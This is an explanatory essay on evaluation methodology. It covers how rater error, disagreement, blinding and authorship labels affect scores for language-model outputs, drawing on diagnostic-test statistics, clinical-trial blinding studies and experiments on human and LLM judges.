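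A wrong reference answer has a stronger effect, because both raters work from it. The output's wording can also mislead both raters. A confident explanation or invented citation that convinces one rater may well convince the other, who reads the same text, especially if neither looks up the claim. Hiding the system's name does not prevent this, because both raters still see the explanation or citation.

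Disagreements limit how accurate the raters can be. A and B gave different verdicts on 14 outputs, and one of them was wrong each time. They therefore made at least 14 mistakes in 400 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot be above 96.5%. The 186 agreements do not guarantee any correct verdicts, because both raters could be wrong on any of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, uses different terms for accuracy and agreement. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of finding out whether a patient has the condition. For comparisons with anything else, the FDA recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests "could agree and both be wrong".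 These percentages also depend on which test is the comparator. For example, B failed 36 of the 40 outputs that A failed, or 90%, but A failed only 36 of the 46 that B failed, or 78%.

### Five unknowns and three free numbers

For correctness verdicts, a rater's sensitivity is the share of truly correct outputs that the rater passes, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect outputs that the rater fails. Two raters therefore have four unknown rates between them, and the true score, the share of outputs that are correct, is a fifth unknown. The two-by-two table of their verdicts has four counts, but only three can vary freely once the total is known. Walter and Irwig point out that three numbers cannot determine five unknowns, even if the raters' errors are independent.

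In A and B's table, both raters passed 150 outputs, both failed 36, and they disagreed on 14, ten of which A passed. Some combination of error rates reproduces these four counts exactly for any true score from 74% to 82%. If neither rater ever passes an incorrect output, the true score is 82%, and A passes 97% of the correct outputs and B 94%. If neither ever fails a correct output, the true score is 74%, and A fails 78% of the incorrect outputs and B 90%.

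Collecting more outputs, even 20,000, would not narrow the range of possible true scores if the proportions in the table stayed the same. The range also assumes that the raters' errors are independent and that the raters do better than chance. Without those assumptions, the table is compatible with any true score from 0% to 100%.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid this problem by treating one rater as correct. Walter and Irwig note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, "at least relative to junior students", and warn that this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If A and B are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, B will appear to be right only 82% of the time when scored against A. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives an example in which comparing a computer's diagnoses with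 a physician's made the computer look less accurate than it was.

### Adding a third rater or a second system

Latent-class models treat the right answer as unknown and estimate it together with the raters' error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the version that is now standard for combining labels from many raters. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, often the majority verdict, and estimates each rater's error rates against those answers. It then uses the rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, so raters who seem unreliable gradually lose influence.

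Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the true score). Dawid and Skene had no proof that such data lead to a unique solution. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), later researchers proved that they do, using the joint patterns of three raters' verdicts.

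Walter and Irwig applied such a model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had each recorded whether the lining of the lung was thickened. Each pair of readers agreed on 93% to 96% of the men, about as often as A and B. But Walter and Irwig estimated from the model that only 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. The high agreement came mostly from men without the condition. The estimates of missed cases are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. When Walter and Irwig instead took the majority verdict as correct, the readers appeared to miss only 15%, 25% and 16% of cases.

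The model cannot show whether the reader with the most apparent errors was the worst, because, as Walter and Irwig note, the results would also fit correlated errors in the other two. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time, but two of them make exactly the same mistakes, while the third errs independently. The first two never disagree, and the third differs from them on 18% of outputs. A latent-class model will fit these data perfectly by estimating that the first two are always right and the third is right only 82% of the time.

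Ariel and colleagues similarly had two raters who were close and one who differed, but their control outputs gave them evidence besides the raters' agreement with each other. With four or more raters, researchers can partly test whether the raters' errors are independent, though Walter and Irwig caution that the test may lack the statistical power to detect dependence.

Hui and Walter showed that two raters, or in their case two medical tests, can be enough if they are used on two populations. Each population provides three free numbers, for a total of six. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. The prevalences must differ, and the tests' errors must be independent within each population. Even then, every solution has a mirror image in which sick and healthy people are swapped, as with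 the p of 0.9 or 0.1 above. Researchers have to choose between the two using prior knowledge, for instance that the established test is better than chance.

Their example compared two tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In 362 patients from the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The match is encouraging, but it checks only the estimates for missed cases, not those for false alarms.

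Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors when the tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example of two skin tests seems to fit that description poorly. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a later study of sheep and goats, did not assume that two antibody tests were independent, because both measure the same biological process, and it added terms for the correlation. Two people who read the same answer under the same rule are more like the two antibody tests than like an X-ray and a blood test.

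Systems X and Y could serve as the two populations if their true scores differ. But the method would then require A and B each to have the same error rates on both systems' outputs. If Y writes more persuasively than X, those rates differ, which would distort the comparison between X and Y most.

### What rater error does to a score

The score that a rater reports consists of the correct outputs that the rater passes and the incorrect outputs that slip through:

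observed score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

| | True score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 80% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 74% |
| System Y, judged equally well | 70% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |
| System Y, errors harder to spot | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 72% |
| System Y, errors harder still to spot | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 75% |

If the raters' error rates are the same for both systems, both scores fall and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. In general, the gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. The systems stay in the same order, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about 290 outputs per system with perfect raters, and about 510 with these raters, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

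Unequal error rates are more dangerous. If specificity falls to 0.7 for Y alone, Y's score rises to 72% and the gap nearly disappears. At 0.6, Y scores higher despite being the worse system. Walter and Irwig describe the same effect in studies of disease, where equal error rates in the sick and the healthy pull an association towards zero, but unequal rates can bias it in either direction. Judging more outputs would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong result.

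Agreement might provide a warning if researchers compute it separately for each system. If the two raters' errors are independent and their specificity on Y's outputs is 0.7, they would agree on 82% of X's outputs and 75% of Y's. But if both raters accept the same false answers from Y, agreement on Y can be as high as on X, or higher.

The true score determines which kind of error matters more. Walter and Irwig say that specificity errors usually bias an estimate of prevalence more than sensitivity errors do, since most people in a typical screening study are healthy. With a strong language model, most outputs are correct, so wrongly failing a few percent of them can bias the score more than wrongly passing incorrect ones. Suppose the true score is 95%, sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is only 0.7. The raters wrongly fail 4.75% of all outputs and wrongly pass 1.5%, so the observed score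 is 91.75%, which is too low even though they pass 30% of incorrect outputs.

### The Rogan and Gladen correction

If sensitivity and specificity are known, researchers can solve the equation above for the true score. Rogan and Gladen gave the result in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the raw share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is:

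corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For X this gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.80, and for Y, with equal error rates, (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70. But if specificity on Y's outputs is 0.7 and the researchers apply the 0.9 they measured on X's, they will correct Y's observed 72% to 77.5% and report a gap of 2.5 percentage points instead of the true 10.

For automated graders, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating error rates on a calibration set, a smaller collection of outputs that also have trusted labels, which people normally supply. When the raters themselves are people, the trusted labels need a more reliable basis than another ordinary verdict, such as a check of the primary source or errors that the researchers planted in the outputs.

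*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the correction. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of review comments on scientific papers into similar and not similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, giving a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If it called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. But the specificity estimate is based on only three mistakes, which are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so all of that 5% could be error. The paper's confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both error rates, but still rely on the assumption that those rates are constant across all the pairs.

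The correction can fail when there are fewer labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an automated judge checked whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. An overall rate can be roughly right even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong. The paper's judge made 24 mistakes, but 8 were false positives and 16 were false negatives, so they partly cancelled out and moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

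*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies two further limits. The correction becomes unstable as sensitivity + specificity approaches 1, because its denominator approaches zero. One calibration set works for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, the assumption that failed for Y.

### Whether to judge more outputs once

Two matching verdicts can both be wrong, so a team might reasonably ask why it should pay for two. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that it should not for one common purpose, which is using a fixed budget of imperfect human labels to find out which of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes) is more accurate. If the budget is large enough, the chance of picking the better classifier is higher with one label on each item than with a majority vote of several labels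 on fewer items.

For a fixed number of labels, labelling more items once detects a difference between two classifiers better than labelling fewer items three times and taking the majority. If a share q of labels is right, label errors multiply the measured gap between the classifiers by 2q − 1, which is 0.6 when q is 0.8. A majority of three independent raters is then right 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor to 0.792 and makes the measured gap 1.32 times as large. Using the same labels on three times as many items instead reduces the random noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. This is the larger improvement at every value of q above one half, because the majority vote never enlarges the gap by more than 1.5 times.

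The theorem covers odd numbers of labels. If two independent labels are each right with probability q and a coin toss settles conflicts, the final label is right with probability q² + q(1 − q) = q, so the second label adds no accuracy. Blinded two-rater studies usually do better by bringing in a third person when the raters disagree. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that this could make multiple labels more competitive, but do not analyse it.

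Their set-up also differs from judging free text, because each item has one label against which both classifiers' answers are compared, whereas X and Y write different answers that each need a verdict. The argument still seems to carry over when rating errors are independent and equally common for both systems. In the example with true scores of 80% and 70%, if each rater is right 90% of the time, a team using one verdict per output needs about 510 verdicts per system. If two raters judge each output and a third settles conflicts, 97.2% of the final labels are right and about 340 outputs per system are enough, but judging them takes about 740 verdicts per system.

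The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each label is more likely right than wrong, for every item, and raters' labels on an item are independent draws.
- Labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right.
- Variation in difficulty does not reduce the benefit of voting much more on the second of these groups of items.
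- New items cost almost nothing compared with labels.
- The aim is to rank the classifiers, not to estimate their exact scores.

Dorner and Hardt proved the result only for large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception for smaller budgets. The assumption that raters are at least as accurate where the better classifier is right as where it is wrong looks the least secure for language models. If the worse system writes more convincingly, raters will make more mistakes in its favour, and a large sample of single verdicts can then rank it higher. Dorner and Hardt show that combining several labels per item by vote can sometimes reverse this by reducing the errors. But voting helps only if the raters make different mistakes, so either design can give the wrong result if the same wording convinces them all.

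The main objection to single verdicts is that they contain no evidence about rater error. If each output in the check by Ariel and colleagues had gone to one rater, with no controls, rater B's mistakes would have entered the results and nobody could have recognised them. Dorner and Hardt partly accept this objection, and advise teams to collect several labels on a small sample first, use the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of raters, and only then switch to one label per item.

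Other researchers reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they want to measure something else. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cheapest combination of items and raters that gives reproducible comparisons when human disagreement counts as part of the result. The best designs almost always had more than ten raters per item, though this depended on the metric. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, an account of the same work, notes that two comments can both be labelled "toxic" although raters were nearly split on one and agreed much more on the other. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that modelling each rater's habits across items raises the number of raters needed per item further, in one case from 9 to 20.

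Those findings matter for judgements such as toxicity, where raters may split because their opinions differ. They are less relevant to factual judgements, such as whether an answer gives the right opening date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Splits on factual judgements more often occur because a rater made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and a team can usually find that out with far fewer than ten raters.

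### Using a partial overlap

A team can measure disagreement without having both raters judge every output. With 400 verdicts, A and B could both judge 80 outputs and divide another 240 between them. This would cover 320 outputs, compared with 200 if both raters judged every output and 400 if only one rater judged each. The team should choose the 80 at random from both systems and mix them in with the rest, so that the raters do not take special care over them. It should also divide each system's remaining outputs equally between the raters, so that a lenient rater does not raise one system's score more than the other's.

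The overlap will show whether A and B apply the rule differently, but not which of them is right or what they both got wrong. Finding that out requires checking some of the outputs with a more reliable method. When a reference standard is too costly to use on everyone, the FDA suggests applying it to all the cases where two tests disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, then adjusting the estimates for how the cases were chosen. For the original study of 200 outputs, this would mean checking all 14 disagreements and a random sample of perhaps 40 of the 186 agreements against primary sources. Even if all 40 were right, about a dozen shared mistakes could remain among the 186 at the 95% confidence level.

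## Experiments on hiding which system wrote the output

Raters who see the systems' names may make more mistakes in one system's favour, which can put the wrong system first. Removing the names is easy, so a team can do it without knowing how much it helps. Medical researchers have been measuring the effect of blinding since the 1990s. They have had more reason to, because keeping an assessor from learning which treatment a patient received can take a lot of planning.

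### Assessors in clinical trials

These researchers usually report a ratio of odds ratios. In a trial, the odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. The researchers divide the odds ratio from unblinded assessors by the one from blinded assessors. A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to assessors who knew who had received it.

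Suppose blinded assessors find that 40% of treated patients and 50% of the others did badly, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. If the ratio of odds ratios is 0.64, unblinded assessors would find an odds ratio of 0.43, as if only 30% of the treated patients had done badly.

The figure of 0.64 comes from *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of 24 studies by Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016). It rests on only one of those studies, but a well-designed one, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same subjective outcome in the same trials. Page and colleagues also pooled four studies that compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials and mixed subjective and objective outcomes. The ratio in that analysis was 1.01, or no effect.

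Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) covered 47 studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and rated how much readers should trust each estimate.

| Comparison of unblinded with blinded assessors | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page: within trials, subjective outcomes (1 study) | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 | not rated |
| Page: between trials, all outcomes (4 studies) | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 | not rated |
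| Pitre: within trials (3 studies) | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 | moderate |
| Pitre: between trials (12 studies) | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 | low |
| Pitre: between trials, adjusted (1 study) | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 | very low |

The 0.86 figure deserves the most weight. In the example above, it would turn the 40% into 36%, a modest exaggeration. Comparisons between trials are less trustworthy because trials that skip blinding may have other weaknesses, such as letting recruiters find out which treatment the next patient will get. The adjusted estimate is meant to remove such differences, but it comes from a single study and its interval is compatible with bias in either direction.

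The bias does not always favour the new treatment. Page and colleagues report a ratio of 1.33, based on hazard ratios, for a group of eye-disease trials that compared an oral drug with the same drug given by drip. The oral form therefore looked worse to unblinded assessors, who may have trusted the drip more, although the interval (0.98 to 1.82) just includes 1, meaning no effect. Raters of language models could likewise favour a new model or distrust it, so researchers cannot correct for the bias by assuming its direction.

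### Why a stricter rule should leave less room for bias

An assessor's hopes can influence their judgement of whether a patient seems less depressed, but hardly of whether the patient is alive. The difference between 0.64 and 1.01 seems to confirm this, but the two figures also come from studies with different designs. Better evidence comes from comparing trials with and without double blinding, which hides the treatment from patients and carers as well. Page and colleagues report ratios of 0.77 for subjective outcomes, 0.91 for objective outcomes other than death, and 1.07 for death. These are in the expected order, but their intervals overlap. Pitre and colleagues found that blinding assessors had a similar effect when they looked only at subjective outcomes, where a larger effect would be expected. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that blinding matters more for subjective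 outcomes.

If a rule settles whether an output is correct, a rater who follows it will give the same verdict whichever system wrote the output. A preference for one system therefore matters only for the outputs that the rule leaves open. Suppose these are the 14 outputs on which raters A and B disagreed, seven from each system. A rater who decided all of them in X's favour would put X seven points further ahead than a rater who split them evenly, which is a large bias when the true gap is ten points. If the researchers defined "commit" and left only two doubtful outputs per system, the bias could not exceed two points.

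This assumes that raters find every error the rule covers. A rater who trusts a system may read its answers less closely and miss an invented citation, even when the rule clearly forbids it.

### Human and AI labels on the same text

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how authorship labels affect literary judgement. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells an incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched a named style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw reversed labels.

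| How often judges chose GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between reversed and true labels, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. But an evaluation that failed to hide authorship would show true labels, so its error would be the gap between the first two columns, about 7.5 points for people and 20 for models.

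The labels also named Queneau, so some readers may have favoured a famous author rather than a human one. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and found much the same bias, but only in models. It is unknown how much of the 13.7 points comes from Queneau's reputation.

One of the styles, the lipogram, has an easily checked rule: the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". The published translation never uses it, while GPT-4 used it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs under true labels and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. One model praised it for leaving out the letter. Among human readers, the share choosing GPT-4's version fell from 12 of 31 under true labels to 6 of 33 when it was labelled as human-written. Haverals and Martin conclude that people held to the rule while models relaxed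 it. Their claim about people is generous, since more than a third of the readers who saw true labels preferred the version that broke the rule, and the difference between such small groups could easily be chance. The result for models is a clearer warning, because stated authorship affected their answers even though they were asked which passage fitted the style better and the rule could be checked.

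Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, chose a task that depends less on taste. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Everyone rated comments from the same collection, but different groups received different information about who wrote them.

| Stated author | Mean rating of flawed comments (1 to 5) |
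|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8, with little difference between the groups. Believing that a human had written the comments therefore made people worse at noticing bad arguments, without making them more generous to good ones. For correctness verdicts, this resembles a loss of specificity with no change in sensitivity. The groups who believed that a human was the main author also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Haverals and Martin's readers were faster with labels too, taking about 90 seconds instead of 116. Both results fit the idea that readers rely on a label in place of some of the reading.

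The AI label hardly changed ratings compared with no label, which matters for evaluations of language models because raters usually know that every output comes from a machine. The bias that Nahar and colleagues found would be most harmful in a study comparing a model's answers with human experts' answers, because raters who could tell which answers were human might overlook the experts' mistakes.

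### Why the models' results differ

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No two labels produced reliably different ratings of logic, whereas in Haverals and Martin's experiment labels shifted the models' judgements more than people's. The two experiments differed in several ways, and other studies give some indication of which differences matter.

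The effect of a label depends partly on whether judges choose between passages or rate them. When two passages are about equally good, a slight preference is enough to change which one a judge picks, but it moves a rating only slightly. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, used both choices and ratings in one experiment. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged 30 blog posts that they had written, with true, false or no model names attached. False names moved the share of votes for the best post by up to 50 points, but moved quality ratings by at most 12.

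The task probably matters too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rated the selections one at a time. On a seven-point scale, a model rated a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, regardless of the selection's actual source. So rating items one at a time does not remove the bias if the criteria are open-ended. Using newer models does not remove it either, since the judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

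*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested tasks with verifiable answers, which Chae and colleagues did not, and found a smaller shift. Models rated an answer's reliability about 0.10 points higher, again out of seven, when the prompt said they had written it. The prompts and models differed, so the comparison with 0.43 is rough, but it agrees with the pattern in the clinical trials. The shift in ratings also did not carry over equally to whether the models corrected wrong answers, which is closer to a correctness verdict than a rating is.

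Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals and found that a model rated proposals as more novel and exciting, but less feasible, when it believed they were its own. A team that wanted to adjust scores for known authorship by a fixed amount would therefore need a separate correction for each criterion.

### How far this applies to correctness

Judging literary style is very different from applying a written correctness rule, so the results on style are best treated as showing how labels can affect judgements when little else constrains them. Judging logical fallacies is closer to applying a rule, because an argument can be wrong whatever the reader's taste. However, Nahar and colleagues' participants had only a brief introduction to fallacies and no reference answers to compare the comments with.

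A rater checking whether an answer gives 19 March 1932 as the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge has much less freedom than either group had. A rater deciding whether a chatbot's reply to a depressed patient is "appropriate" has nearly as much freedom as Nahar and colleagues' participants, so bias probably matters about as much there. These comparisons are extrapolations, because none of the experiments asked people to apply a written correctness rule while varying the system's name.

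Model names may also affect judges differently from the words "human" and "AI", because the models have reputations. In the study by Saraf and colleagues, Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when posts were unlabelled and 11% when they were labelled correctly. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. The judges generally treated posts more favourably under the name Claude and less favourably under the name Gemini, so a preference for their own work doesn't fully explain the results. The percentages are rough because the study used only ten blog titles, and all the judges were models. People who follow the field know these reputations too, but it is an open question whether the names affect their judgements as much.

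### Recognising a system without its name

Removing the name does not help much if raters can recognise the system anyway. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. It matched new answers to the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Shuffling the words of an answer hardly reduced accuracy, so much of the information lay in word choice. Accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance, when the task was to distinguish four sizes of one model. Blinding should therefore be more reliable when a team compares versions of one system than when it compares rival systems.

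Those chatbots date from 2024, but the problem persists and is not limited to style. In the study by Chae and colleagues, the story selections consisted only of choices from a fixed list, with no writing by the models. A simple program that looked up the five most similar selections still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In ordinary answers, a system's typical choices might include which examples it gives or which caveats it adds, and reformatting does not remove those.

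People are usually worse at recognising AI writing than classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants distinguished AI-written personal profiles from human ones only 50% to 52% of the time. In other work, training raised accuracy to about 55%. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these frequent users can be accurate, while people who rarely use language models do badly and are too confident. Evaluation teams often recruit raters who know the technology well, and these raters are the most likely to work out which system wrote an output. However, all this evidence concerns telling AI from human writing, and recognising one chatbot among several may be harder.

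When Chae and colleagues hid the labels, most models still gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage disappeared after the team allowed for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that hardly distinguished between them, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent points of the scale. A program could detect a trace of the models' choices, but the models apparently did not use it to favour themselves.

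Hiding the raters' identities can also be difficult. A language model may be a poor choice of adjudicator if it reads both raters' written reasons and is not supposed to know who wrote them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the people who wrote anonymous peer reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded for 28% of the reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-generated, and longer texts were easier for every model. A human adjudicator who works with both raters might also recognise their prose.

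### Removing style and format

One way to limit leakage is to make all outputs look alike. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) removed model-specific formatting and stylistic markers "where possible" before other models ranked the answers. Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of their judges, rewrite all the research proposals in a uniform style.

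Sun and colleagues' results suggest that neither formatting instructions nor rewriting by another model hides the source from a good classifier. When four smaller models were asked to answer in plain text, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and when they were asked for a single short paragraph, it fell to 93.0%. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased or translated the answers. Human raters may rely more on visible habits such as headings and bullet points, so removing these could hide the source from people better than from a classifier, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

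If a model rewrites the outputs to hide their source, raters no longer judge what the system produced. Consider the answer "It opened on 19 March 1932, though some records give 20 March." A rewriting model might well drop the second half as clutter, which would turn the output on which A and B disagreed into a clear pass. It could also correct a small mistake or introduce one. Systems instructed to avoid formatting may answer differently than they would for users, who will not normally give that instruction.

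For correctness verdicts, masking outputs lightly is usually a better compromise than having a model rewrite them. A script can display every output in the same font, remove headings and bold type, and replace any mention of the system's own name, but leave the other wording unchanged. It should keep a table or code block intact when the rule depends on its layout. If a team uses a model to rewrite outputs, it can have raters judge a sample in both forms, some weeks apart, and count how many verdicts change.

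### Asking raters to guess the source

A team can test its blinding by asking raters, after they finish, which system they think wrote each output. Some trials of psychological treatments use a similar check. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 trials, seven of which had assessors guess which treatment patients had received.

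Two indices summarise such guesses. James and colleagues proposed one in 1996 that runs from 0, when everyone guesses correctly, to 1, when everyone answers "don't know", with random guessing at 0.5. Bang and colleagues proposed another in 2004, which is calculated separately for each group:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

Here random guessing gives 0 and guessing correctly every time gives 1. The second index is more informative for comparing systems because it shows whether a rater names one system more often than the other. A rater who guesses at random but names X 70% of the time will score about 0.40 on X's outputs and −0.40 on Y's, and the two scores cancel out.

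O'Keeffe explains that guesses can reflect hunches about which treatment works instead of leaked information. Suppose a rater believes X is better and guesses X for every correct output and Y for every incorrect one. If X is right on 80 of its 100 outputs and Y on 70, the index is 0.60 for X and −0.40 for Y. The rater has guessed right 110 times out of 200 without recognising either system. A larger gap between the systems would make the blinding look even worse.

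One partial remedy is to analyse the guesses separately for outputs the rater passed and outputs they failed. The rater in this example guesses X for everything they passed, so their guesses within that group do not distinguish X from Y. If a rater can still tell the systems apart among outputs with the same verdict, style or some other clue is a more likely explanation, though differences in quality that the verdict does not capture could also contribute. It also helps to ask raters what gave the source away, because their answers can show whether they relied on a stylistic habit ("it always ends with a question") or on quality ("it was the good one").

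Small tests cannot show that blinding worked. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), raters who guessed whether chat messages came from a person or a model were right 55.3% of the time (95% interval 44.7% to 65.4%). That is close to chance, but the interval is wide enough that the raters might have recognised quite a few of the messages.

Recording leaks as they happen is often more useful. O'Keeffe found that assessors in eight trials noted when they had become unblinded, and that in 11 trials someone else did the later assessments after a leak. In two trials, the interviews were recorded so that a new assessor could rate them with the revealing parts removed. This is easier with text. A rater who sees the system's name in an output can flag the output without judging it, and a colleague can judge a copy with the name removed.

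None of this measures whether recognition changes verdicts. To measure that, a team would have to randomly label outputs with the true names, swapped names or no names, as Haverals and Martin did. If raters normally pass 80% of outputs, the team would need about 1,100 outputs in each of two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift. Few teams have the resources to do this for each new rule, which is a good reason to hide the names without waiting for proof that they affect verdicts.

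### Seeing another verdict first

The system's name can sway a rater, but a verdict already on the screen may have a stronger effect because it answers the same question the rater has to decide. Psychologists call this anchoring.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 paid online annotators to label 200 excerpts from community discussions about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested.

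| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the labels that people gave and adds fewer others. GPT-4's labels were identical in the two columns, so the improvement came entirely from differences in the human labels. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimous agreement was highest when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Annotators adopted suggestions even when told that they came from AI.

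Two annotators who see the same suggestion will also agree more often, and an agreement coefficient cannot show that they copied it. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, people marked one theme, basing decisions on data, in four excerpts when they worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Nobody knows which count is more accurate, because the task has no independent right answers. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that tired annotators had missed, but a team cannot use the assisted labels to evaluate GPT-4, because GPT-4 helped produce them.

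The annotators were not experts and the themes were open to interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for factual verdicts. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a weaker effect even for emotions in text. Two annotators reviewed a model's labels on 40 fragments and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels for another 160 fragments. A test with two people and 40 fragments is weak evidence for giving up independent judgement. Showing labels may not save time either. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took longer with suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

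A human colleague's verdict can presumably anchor a rater in the same way, so a safe design hides both. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators rated 100 texts without seeing the model's identity, the experimental condition, the automated scores or one another's judgements.

Raters can see an automated verdict once the team has stored their own. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators labeled conversations alone and then reviewed those where they and the automated judge disagreed. After seeing the judge's label and reasons, they accepted many of the verdicts they had originally contradicted. The paper treats this as information about ambiguous cases, not as independent agreement. That caution is right, because the annotators reviewed only their disagreements with the judge. The second round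 could therefore only increase their agreement with it, and gave them no chance to correct mistakes they shared with it.

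## Evaluations in which the written rule caused the disagreement

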